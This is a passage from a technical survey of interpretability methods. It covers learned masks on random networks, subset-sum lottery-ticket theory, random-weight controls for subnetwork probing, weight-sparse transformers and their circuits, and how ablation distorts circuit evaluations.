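Having more masks to choose from leads to better subnetworks. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues got better subnetworks from wider networks even when they fixed the number of weights to keep. Accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest. *Slot Machines* (2021) widens the choice by offering several fixed random values for each connection. On MNIST, two values per connection gave 97.0% accuracy and eight gave 98.2%.

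These subnetworks are not winning tickets. When Ramanujan and colleagues trained the weights of those they found in ResNet-50, accuracy reached about 73.6%, compared with 73.5% for a random subnetwork of the same size.

The accuracies above were measured on images that the search had not trained on. A supermask can therefore work on new inputs even though the weights are random, so testing a circuit on new prompts cannot rule out that the search built the circuit rather than found one already in the network.

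### Subset sums

A mask can work well on random weights because it can select several whose sum is close to the weight a network needs. Suppose the network needs a weight of 0.36 and has five random numbers: 0.83, −0.61, 0.27, −0.14 and 0.48. The nearest single number is 0.27, which is off by 0.09, but 0.83 − 0.61 + 0.27 − 0.14 is 0.35, which is off by only 0.01. A mask can produce this sum by keeping four of five parallel connections.

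A set of 20 numbers has 1,048,576 subsets. If the numbers come from the range −1 to 1, their subset sums typically spread over a range about 10 wide, so the average gap between neighbouring sums is about 0.00001. Each additional number doubles the count of subsets. The number of random values needed to approximate a weight to within ε therefore grows only with log(1/ε), while finding a single random value that close takes on the order of 1/ε draws.

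*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof that pruning a wide enough random network can approximate any target network. It matched each target weight with a single random weight, which required a width on the order of d⁵l²/ε² for a target of width d and depth l, where ε is the approximation error. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) used subset sums instead of single weights. They replaced each target connection with many two-step paths. The effective weight of a path is the product of its two random weights, and the mask keeps a set of paths whose products add up to the target weight. Because the units set negative values to zero, one group of paths handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones.

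Their theorem covers fully connected networks. The random network must have twice the target's depth, and a width of about

d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

times a constant, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a target with 100 units per layer, two layers and both ε and δ equal to 0.01, the older formula gives 4 × 10¹⁴ and the newer one about 1,000, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes independent random weights, inputs of length at most 1, and a target whose layers never lengthen their inputs. Counting masks shows that the logarithm is unavoidable for two-layer networks, since a narrower network has too few subnetworks to approximate every target.

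With probability 1 − δ, a single random network contains a good approximation of every target of that shape at once. If one target adds two numbers and another multiplies them, the network contains approximations of both, along with many wrong rules. So the existence of a subnetwork for a task is almost no evidence about the network it came from.

A subnetwork that exists can still be hard to find, and in the worst case the search is computationally intractable. Pensia and colleagues tried the construction on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights, approximating each weight by the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers. Solving all the subset-sum problems took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores and preserved the network's accuracy of 97.19%. However, the method used the trained weights as targets, while a search for a circuit has only examples of the behaviour.

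The theorem doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because its weights are not independent random numbers. But a large language model has far more weights than a network built only to choose between two names, for example, so a search for that behaviour has many spare weights it could combine. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so in practice.

### The same search on trained and random models

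A subnetwork that performs a task is evidence about a trained model only if the same search does clearly worse on a suitable control. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) includes this comparison in its evaluation of Subnetwork Probing. Researchers often test what a language model encodes by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal signals. A flexible probe can learn the task by itself, and Cao and colleagues hoped that a mask over the frozen model would learn less of it that way.

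They applied both methods to BERT in three conditions: with its pretrained weights, with a random encoder (the layers that combine information from different words), and with both a random encoder and random word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words). The ordinary probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. Both methods also trained a small output layer for the task, so the mask results don't come from the mask alone. The table also includes results from training all the weights. Higher scores are better.

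| Task and method | Pretrained | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parts of speech, all weights trained | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Grammatical dependencies, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies, probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies, all weights trained | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
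| Names of people and places, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places, probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Names of people and places, all weights trained | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

For grammatical dependencies, the mask scored 33 points higher on the pretrained model than on the one with a random encoder, which is good evidence that the pretrained encoder contains information useful for parsing. For parts of speech, the difference was only 6 points. Cao and colleagues expected the random encoder to do fairly well on this task because its embeddings were intact and a word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone. Without the random baseline, the pretrained model's score of 93.4 would look like much stronger evidence about the encoder than it is. With the random encoder, the mask did slightly better than training all the weights.

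Cao and colleagues conclude that their method is better than the probe at finding what a model contains and worse at learning tasks on its own. The pretrained results support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is mixed. With a random encoder, the two methods scored within 1.3 points on every task. With everything random, the mask scored much lower than the probe on names and a little lower on dependencies, but higher on parts of speech. Kumon and Yanaka chose the method for its reputation for adding little of its own, but that reputation holds only for some tasks.

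In pretrained BERT, the subnetwork for tagging parts of speech lay in lower layers than the one for parsing dependencies, and the one for recognizing names lay higher still. But in an encoder with random weights, the kept weights were spread evenly over the layers.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) ran a similar control on a network with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received one handwritten digit, and the network had to output one of the two digits depending on whether both were odd or both even. They used edge-popup to learn masks that kept 5% of the weights and recognised only one of the digits, then measured the share of the kept weights in each half.

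An earlier version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) reports that the masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, but gives no figures. Retraining the whole output layer gave excellent results even when the recurrent weights were random, so that test was useless for measuring what each half of the network had learned. To fix this, the researchers forced the signal through five neurons before the output. The published version measures specialisation by probing, ablation and correlation instead of masks.

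### Choosing a fair control

A random network can fail for reasons unrelated to what the trained one has learned. In the ImageNet experiments, replacing normally distributed weights with weights of equal magnitude raised the ResNet-50 subnetwork's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.6%. A badly scaled control would make a trained model look better than it should. Conmy and colleagues' scrambled model reduces this problem because shuffling preserves the magnitudes of the trained weights.

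The search settings also matter. Zhou and colleagues needed learning rates between 20 and 100 for their masks, which they admit may seem absurd. If researchers tune a search on the trained model and reuse its settings on the random one, as Lepori and colleagues did, the random network may do badly only because nobody tuned the search for it. As a complementary control, researchers can keep the trained weights and run the search on a nonsense task.

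### Limits on the search

A mask with fewer entries gives the search less room to build its own solution. BERT's encoder has 72 large weight matrices of 768 × 768, and Cao and colleagues varied how many weights each mask entry controlled. Masking whole matrices takes 72 entries, masking neurons takes 55,296, and masking single weights takes about 42 million. On pretrained BERT, even 72 entries gave high scores for parts of speech and dependencies. A grammar can hardly be stored in 72 yes-or-no choices, although the trained output layer may hold part of the solution.

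The effect of a mask also depends on the size of the parts it removes. A mask over single weights can give a neuron a new response by changing which inputs it adds up. In a two-layer network, a mask that can only keep or remove whole neurons leaves the responses of the remaining hidden neurons unchanged. The known guarantees reflect this difference. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* shows that pruning neurons can approximate two-layer targets that have the same first-layer weights as the random network. For convolutional networks pruned in whole groups of weights, *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) assumes a polynomially larger network rather than a logarithmically larger one.

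Requiring sparsity also reduces the number of possible masks. In a network with a million weights, there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to keep half of them, but only about 2^81,000 ways to keep 1%. That is still enormous, so a sparse mask also needs a control.

### Useful structure that the model may not use

Even a large advantage over a fair control doesn't show that the trained model uses the subnetwork. Cao and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which masks adapted an image classifier to tasks it had not been trained on. Its trained weights were useful for those tasks, but the classifier had no mechanism for performing them before someone chose the mask. Similarly, BERT isn't pretrained to produce grammatical analyses. The 33-point advantage shows that its encoder contains structure that helps with grammatical analysis, but not whether BERT uses the same neurons that way when it processes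 text.

The XOR network from the start of this account contains a subnetwork that computes a rule the full network doesn't use. Holding h₁ and h₂ at their means, 1 and 0.25, and leaving h₃ free makes the output y = 2.5 − h₃, which is negative only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. This subnetwork computes "if x₁, then x₂" correctly for all four inputs. A search for that rule would succeed without changing any weights, but replacing h₃ with a constant leaves all four of the full network's answers unchanged.

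## Training a model with sparse weights from the start

A mask search can draw on a huge number of spare weights in a dense model, but far fewer in a model trained with few nonzero weights. A sparse model may also learn differently, because a neuron with only a few connections can't easily serve many purposes at once. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of this idea on small language models that predict Python code.

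### Pruning after every training step

Their models are transformers in the style of GPT-2, usually with eight layers. The layers communicate through 2,048 shared numbers called residual channels, which every layer can read and add to. After each batch of training text, the procedure does the following:

1. The optimiser updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the k entries with the largest absolute values stay, and all the others go back to zero.
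3. Over the first half of training, k falls steadily from the full number of entries to its target.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

Suppose a matrix may keep only two nonzero entries out of four, and its entries are currently 0.50, 0.06, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.51, 0.04, 0.05 and −0.01. The two with the largest magnitudes, 0.51 and 0.05, stay and the others are set to zero, so the third connection replaces the second. This is magnitude pruning repeated at every training step. Deleting a weight from a finished model damages computations that the remaining weights learned to share with it. During training, the remaining weights can adapt after each deletion, and a deleted connection can return if a gradient update makes its weight large enough.

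Gao and colleagues also tried the hard-concrete distribution that Louizos and colleagues designed for learning sparse weights. It gave a slightly higher loss on a toy language task at every level of sparsity, so they kept the simpler rule.

Sparsity alone would make a model less capable, so the researchers also made the models wider. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed while the number of neurons grows, each neuron has fewer connections on average, and there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights. These wider models had a lower loss and smaller circuits. Making the weights sparser at a fixed width gave smaller circuits but a higher loss.

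Alongside its sparse weights, each model has one dense table that gives every token (a word or piece of code) a score for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It handles simple pairs of neighbouring tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to store them.

### The circuits still come from a learned mask

Even a model with so few weights is too large to read in full. Gao and colleagues therefore chose 20 simple tasks and searched for a circuit for each. Every task is a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

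Their search is a form of Subnetwork Probing that masks whole nodes, penalises each one it keeps, and trains the mask with a variant of the straight-through estimator. They replace each deleted node's value with its average over the training text. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Training with sparse weights doesn't remove the doubts about learned masks. The search optimizes for the right answer rather than for the model's own output. Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune its settings, and they say this improved results dramatically. After the search they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's outputs, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. These choices all help the search fit the task. A sparse model should have fewer useful combinations of weights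 for the search to find than a dense one, but only a search on a scrambled or untrained sparse model could show how many remain, and Gao and colleagues don't report one.

Gao and colleagues defend their use of mean ablation instead of resampling from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Resampling between them would leave the name intact everywhere, so the search could drop the part of the model that copies the name without penalty. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search has to keep that part. They concede, however, that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, under which every node outside the circuit could take any value it has on ordinary text. That standard was much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

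At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuits were also necessary, since ablating their few nodes and leaving everything else intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Query Circuits* found that removing even a poor circuit can break a model.

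### What the edge count measures

An edge here is a nonzero weight between two nodes in the circuit. If 30 nodes each take input from the same 30 others, a dense model has 900 edges between them. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are placed at random, the expected number of edges is 0.9. Sparsity can therefore cut the number of edges a thousandfold without changing the number of nodes.

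The surviving edges in these circuits are not random, since a working circuit needs connected nodes. Twelve random nodes at that density would share fewer than 0.1 edges on average, while the string-closing circuit has nine among its twelve nodes. But a 16-fold difference in edges is still hard to interpret. Suppose a dense circuit has 40 nodes that each read from the same 40 others, which makes 1,600 edges. A sparse circuit with 100 edges could have 10 nodes that each read from 10 others, leaving a quarter as many nodes to understand. It could also have 40 nodes that each read from two or three of 40 others, leaving just as many nodes to understand as in the dense circuit, which is what happened in Zhang's pruned vision transformers.

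Gao and colleagues penalise nodes in their search, so the runs that gave their edge counts could also give node counts. A large drop in nodes would show that sparse training had concentrated the task in fewer units, which a drop in edges alone cannot show.

The choice of mask also favours the sparse models. A node mask keeps every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. In a dense circuit, many of those weights may contribute almost nothing, and an edge mask like Bhaskar and colleagues' could remove them. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, but that they chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

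Evidence from other models is mixed. A replication by Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found circuits with clearly fewer nodes in sparse models on two of three tasks, and mixed results on the third. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons in ordinary dense models are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's activations with a few active features at a time. If that holds widely, circuits in dense models may already have fairly few neurons, and much of the advantage of sparse training would come from having fewer connections.

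Simpler connections are still useful, because a neuron in a dense model may read from thousands of channels, too many for anyone to inspect each weight. But fewer connections don't necessarily make the signals simpler. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. The results were noisy, but this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger.

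### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw all of them. It works in two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head carries the type of mark to the end of the string.

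An attention head compares a query q from the current position with a key k from each token so far, and averages the tokens' values v with weights that depend on the match:

output = Σₜ aₜvₜ,  where aₜ = exp(q·kₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ)

In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes double marks from single ones. Suppose q·k is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 19 other tokens. Since e^5 is about 148, the opening mark gets an attention weight of 148/(148 + 19), or about 0.89. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are zero, the output is +0.89 or −0.89. The sign of the output determines which mark closes the string.

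The query appears to be the same everywhere. When Gao and colleagues held it constant in the whole model on ordinary training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it. They also examined the circuit's nodes on ordinary text. One node they highlighted was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but not every node was so consistent. These observations concern the intact model, so they provide a partial role check, which most circuits never get.

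The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may do something else on other text. Still, 41 is a small number, and Gao and colleagues think a person could have found this circuit by following the edges, without data from the task.

### Counting brackets, and an attack

Another task is to decide whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. Here the circuit works in three steps:

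1. Several channels mark each opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives every token nearly the same weight, so its output is the average of these marks over the text so far. This average serves as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second attention head acts as a threshold. Its output is positive only if the average is high enough, and the model then predicts two closing brackets.

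A model that averages should make particular mistakes. Here is an invented example in which the threshold is 0.075:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.100 | Two brackets (wrong) |

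Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both made the model give wrong answers. The long lists did so even when the model was unpruned, and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average.

This is better evidence for the circuit than its task loss, because the search didn't use such inputs and the circuit predicted errors that a correct description of the task would not. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models. That result doesn't show that the dense models also average over brackets, because they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

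The diagram of this circuit is simpler than what the search returned because Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two signals to compensate, which the mask can't do. One of the removed parts mostly amplified the average. Replacing its output in the full model with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the copy reproduced most of its effect. The six channels in the final description have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and 59 nodes left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

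Gao and colleagues also interpreted a circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. They describe this circuit as only partly disentangled. Each of the three examples took about a day of work, and they chose all three because they looked simple, so the examples don't show how readable the circuits for the other 17 tasks are.

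### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On the H100, a common processor, those units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Training also takes extra computation and memory because any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, so the program has to compute and store updates for all of them.

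Gao and colleagues believe that better programs could recover some of this, but that these sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also say it is still difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope to build readable models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger dense models. Their main evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike is that both predict the same tokens poorly. The models' errors agree about as closely as those of two dense models with different random starts. But models with different circuits could still make similar errors, because much of the difficulty comes from the text.

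### Can a person explain a single weight?

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. Their method does not require choosing a task or searching for a mask.

They first set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules in the form of short Python functions. One rule, for example, picks out the words "import" and "from". To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

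recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A rule that applied everywhere would recover 100% but explain nothing, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also restored the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. They required this to recover at most 25% of the effect, the rule itself to recover at least 75%, and the rule to apply to at most half of the text.

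They tested two sparse models and two dense ones. One sparse model came from Gao and colleagues. Drori had trained the other on simple stories, along with a dense model of the same architecture. The other dense model was Pythia-70m, trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strictest test used ten new samples of text and required the average score to pass reliably.

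| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which differ mainly in the sparsity constraint. Under the strictest test, the sparse model has about six times as many weights with a working explanation as the dense one. The result depends a good deal on the test used. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference listing of the study, reports working explanations for 17–35% of weights in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. These figures match the results of the test on one new sample.

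Part of the difference may arise because a weight's effect is harder to measure in a dense model. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one changes the loss very little, and noise makes it harder for a rule to pass reliably. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights whose removal had effects of similar size, the sparse models still did better, so effect size doesn't explain the whole advantage. The absolute percentages are less reliable. They changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

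Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the rules use only nearby tokens. A weight that matters inside an open string, for instance, would need a rule based on where the string began. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros when they say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. Zeros need no explanation, and they make up about 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model.

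A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. The study's examples suggest that these rules can still be informative. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights pick out one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others, so the weights describe the neuron in more detail than its overall activity does.

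### Training for clusters

Besides sparsity, one can try to build modularity into a network during training, as Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) did in *Seeing is Believing*. They conjecture that ordinary networks lack visible modules because neither the loss nor the usual penalties depend on the order of the neurons in a layer. In the XOR network, for example, swapping h₁ and h₃ along with their edges would leave the loss and penalties unchanged, so training does not favor placing related neurons together. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, produced visible modules on small tasks such as computing symbolic formulas, where the modules reflected the parts of the formula.

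Filan and colleagues trained MLPs for clusters in two ways, by adding a measure of clustering to the loss and by starting from weights that were already clustered. The networks became more clustered and stayed almost as accurate. This shows that accuracy doesn't depend on tangled connections, at least in small networks. But once training rewards clusters, their presence is no longer evidence about how networks naturally organise a task. Similarly, sparse training forces a model to have few connections, so the useful evidence comes from results that the training didn't force, such as the bracket model's predicted mistakes.

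### New units for an existing dense model

Sparse and modular training both produce new models, while most people want to understand the dense models they already have. Pruning a dense model can only delete connections between its existing units. Another approach is to create new units that need fewer connections between them.

Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, and all 16 weights are 0.5. Deleting half of the weights would remove, on average, half of the terms in each output. But a single new unit could compute exactly the same outputs with eight connections, by adding up the four inputs and sending half of the total to each output. The original layer's computation already had this simple structure, but no subset of its weights could show it.

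New units raise a different problem, which is showing that they describe the original dense model. Researchers have tried at least three ways of constructing them, and each relates the units to that model differently.

### Bridges to a separate sparse model

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of small translators, one that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse.

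Besides the usual loss for predicting text, the training penalises errors in these translations. It also runs hybrids, in which either the dense or the sparse model processes a text up to some point and the other takes over through a bridge. The hybrids' predictions have to stay close to the dense model's. Two models with four attention and four MLP layers each could be combined in 256 ways, so the training uses only hybrids that switch once.

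To test the result, Gao and colleagues found a circuit in the sparse model for the string-closing task and hand-picked a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They calculated how its activation would change if a double mark were a single one, translated that change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second task, they made a line that began with "return" look like one that began with "while". The effect was weaker, but the dense model became more likely to end the line with a colon.

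These experiments intervene on the dense model itself, so they show that it has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that its output depends on that direction. They are weaker evidence of how the dense model computes with it, because the bridges match the states of the two models between layers, and two layers can turn the same input into the same output in different ways. The 12-node circuit also came from a different sparse model, trained without bridges, though Gao and colleagues say that the bridged model's circuit resembles it. They call this work preliminary. To apply the method to larger models, they suggest training a bridged model on only a narrow set of important texts, such as those in which a model deceives or refuses, which would take less compute.

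### Factoring the weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, build new units directly from a dense model's weights. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit. The column determines which inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which outputs it writes to, as in the example with 16 equal weights. Real matrices seldom factor so neatly, so the method looks for the A and B that best reproduce the layer's outputs on some sample text, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries:

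minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h,  with ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

No exact solution is practical, so the program improves A and B in turn.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. They needed only a few thousand tokens of sample text to keep the model's loss close to the original, while alternative methods that train new units needed about a million. One of these alternatives is the transcoder, a network with many rarely active features that learns to imitate an MLP layer. They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and held the others at their average values. Their circuits needed fewer edges and fewer units than the transcoder's to preserve the behaviour equally well. Counting units as well as edges makes the comparison easier to interpret.

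They also tested two dense factorisations to see whether any factorisation would work as well. Both reproduced the matrix exactly but needed more edges, which suggests that the sparsity of A and B is what reduces the edge count. However, every unit in a dense factorisation connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of this matrix, so these controls start with a large disadvantage. The result shows that sparse factors give circuits with fewer connections, but not that they divide the computation in a more meaningful way.

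Replacing a single matrix leaves most of the dense model in place. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors added up and the loss reached 3.90. Finetuning the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained sparsely from the start, reached 3.45 after seeing about 140 times as much text.

This finetuning has the same drawback as recovery finetuning after pruning. It trains the new model to predict text rather than to match the original GPT-2, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the new model resembles GPT-2 more closely. The comparison is also a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach. The sparse model had about 32% of its weights left, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues had switched off the limit on active neurons.

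In one experiment, Yan and colleagues tested the original model. They took the inputs that one new unit reads and used them to edit the original matrix in layer 8, so that a signal on those inputs would favour "down" over "left". On the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the model's margin for "down" by 0.216, and it had almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. Edits based on random units had larger side effects for the same gain. This suggests that the unit reads something specific in the dense model. But Yan and colleagues supplied the output direction themselves, so the experiment tests only the unit's input side, and they measured the gain on only one prompt.

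Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix can have many sparse factorisations and that theirs depends on the sample text, the starting point and the sparsity limit. When they cut the number of nonzero entries by 75%, the product AB differed from W by about 41% of W's overall size, even though the model's loss rose only modestly. AB may therefore behave quite differently from W on unusual inputs, which the sample text doesn't represent.

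### Interference between features

A dense model's weights might also become readable if one expressed them as connections between features. Superposition makes this difficult. In the earlier example, two units represented three features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If one layer writes features in these directions and the next reads them in the same directions, the connection between any two features is the product of their directions:

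| From \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A's suppression of B serves no purpose. The −0.5 appears because three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. Connections like these between features are called virtual weights, and those that are useless or harmful are called interference weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the big advantage of sparse training is that it avoids interference weights. If the neurons and channels are the features, a zero weight means that two features have no connection. That condition is only partly true in his team's models.

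Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a dense one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP, then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

In one of the clearest examples, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it remains because it usually makes almost no difference.

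Turner and colleagues measure that difference by a weight's effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance is calculated with the model's probabilities *p* for those tokens. If a weight changes the score of just one token, adding 2, and that token has a probability of 0.3, the result for that passage is ½ × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the result is 0.0002. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

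Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight helps or harms the model, so they also measured how the loss changed when they removed each weight in a sample. The most effective weights nearly always helped, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to both its effectiveness and whether it helped, so reading circuits from the largest connections can be misleading.

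Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but it left about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the original model had. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number, seriously damaged the predictions. In a random sample, almost half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking them would give a much sparser model. They suspect that the description uses the wrong units, and that the same computation might look sparse if, for example, tokens were first grouped by language or part of speech.

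Before any removal, this description follows the original model exactly, apart from a correction for the transcoder's errors, so the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" is present in the dense model. Once that connection is removed, the dense model's weights can't reproduce the description. The table of features A, B and C shows why. Its nine entries pass through only two units, so at least one row must be a combination of the other two. Here, C's row is the sum of the rows for A and B with the signs reversed. If a single −0.5 changes to 0, no row is a combination of the other two, and no weights through two units could produce the new table. The dense model has to keep its interference along with its useful connections, and its other computations have had to work despite that interference.

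## How removing parts changes what the remaining parts do

A mask can delete a harmful connection and keep the useful ones around it, but the remaining nodes then receive inputs that never occur in the full model. Suppose a node computes max(0, a − b), and the mask keeps the node that produces a but removes the one that produces b. If a is 3 and b is 2 on some prompt, the node outputs 1. Replacing b with zero raises the output to 3, and replacing it with its average value, say 4, lowers the output to 0. The node's weights are the same in all three cases. Geng and colleagues call this change in the remaining nodes' inputs context distortion.

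### Effects that cancel

Suppose three nodes add +4, +3 and −3 to a model's score for the right answer.

| Nodes removed | Score for the right answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| The +3 node | 1 | −3 |
| The −3 node | 7 | +3 |
| Both | 4 | 0 |

Removing the last two nodes together leaves the score at 4. A mask search usually adds a penalty for every node it keeps, so it will tend to remove both. The one-node circuit then matches the model's output exactly, although each of the removed nodes changes that output by 3. The match may hold only for prompts like this one. If the nodes contribute +4, +3 and −1 on another prompt, the full model's score is 6 and the circuit's is still 4.

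A search can also create a behaviour that the full model lacks, by removing a node that cancels another node's effect. Suppose two nodes add +5 and −5 to the score of a word that the model never predicts. Removing only the −5 node makes the word likely. A model with thousands of nodes has many such combinations.

Sufficiency scores can hide the effects of removing parts of a model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts from a small language model. Circuits of 20 neurons gave the expected word, on average, 1.01 times its probability in the full model. This ratio can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the word on balance. But the full model gave each expected word a probability of at least 0.8, so the ratio could not exceed 1.25, which left little room for suppression to show.

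*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a larger discrepancy in the language model Llama-3B. The model kept 69.9% of its accuracy when all attention heads outside a comparison set, labelled "near-zero", were set to zero. It lost only 5.6% of its accuracy when that set alone was removed. The paper suggests that zero ablation can make a set look good because the model has redundant heads, or because it also removes heads that interfere.

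### Rescaling by LayerNorm

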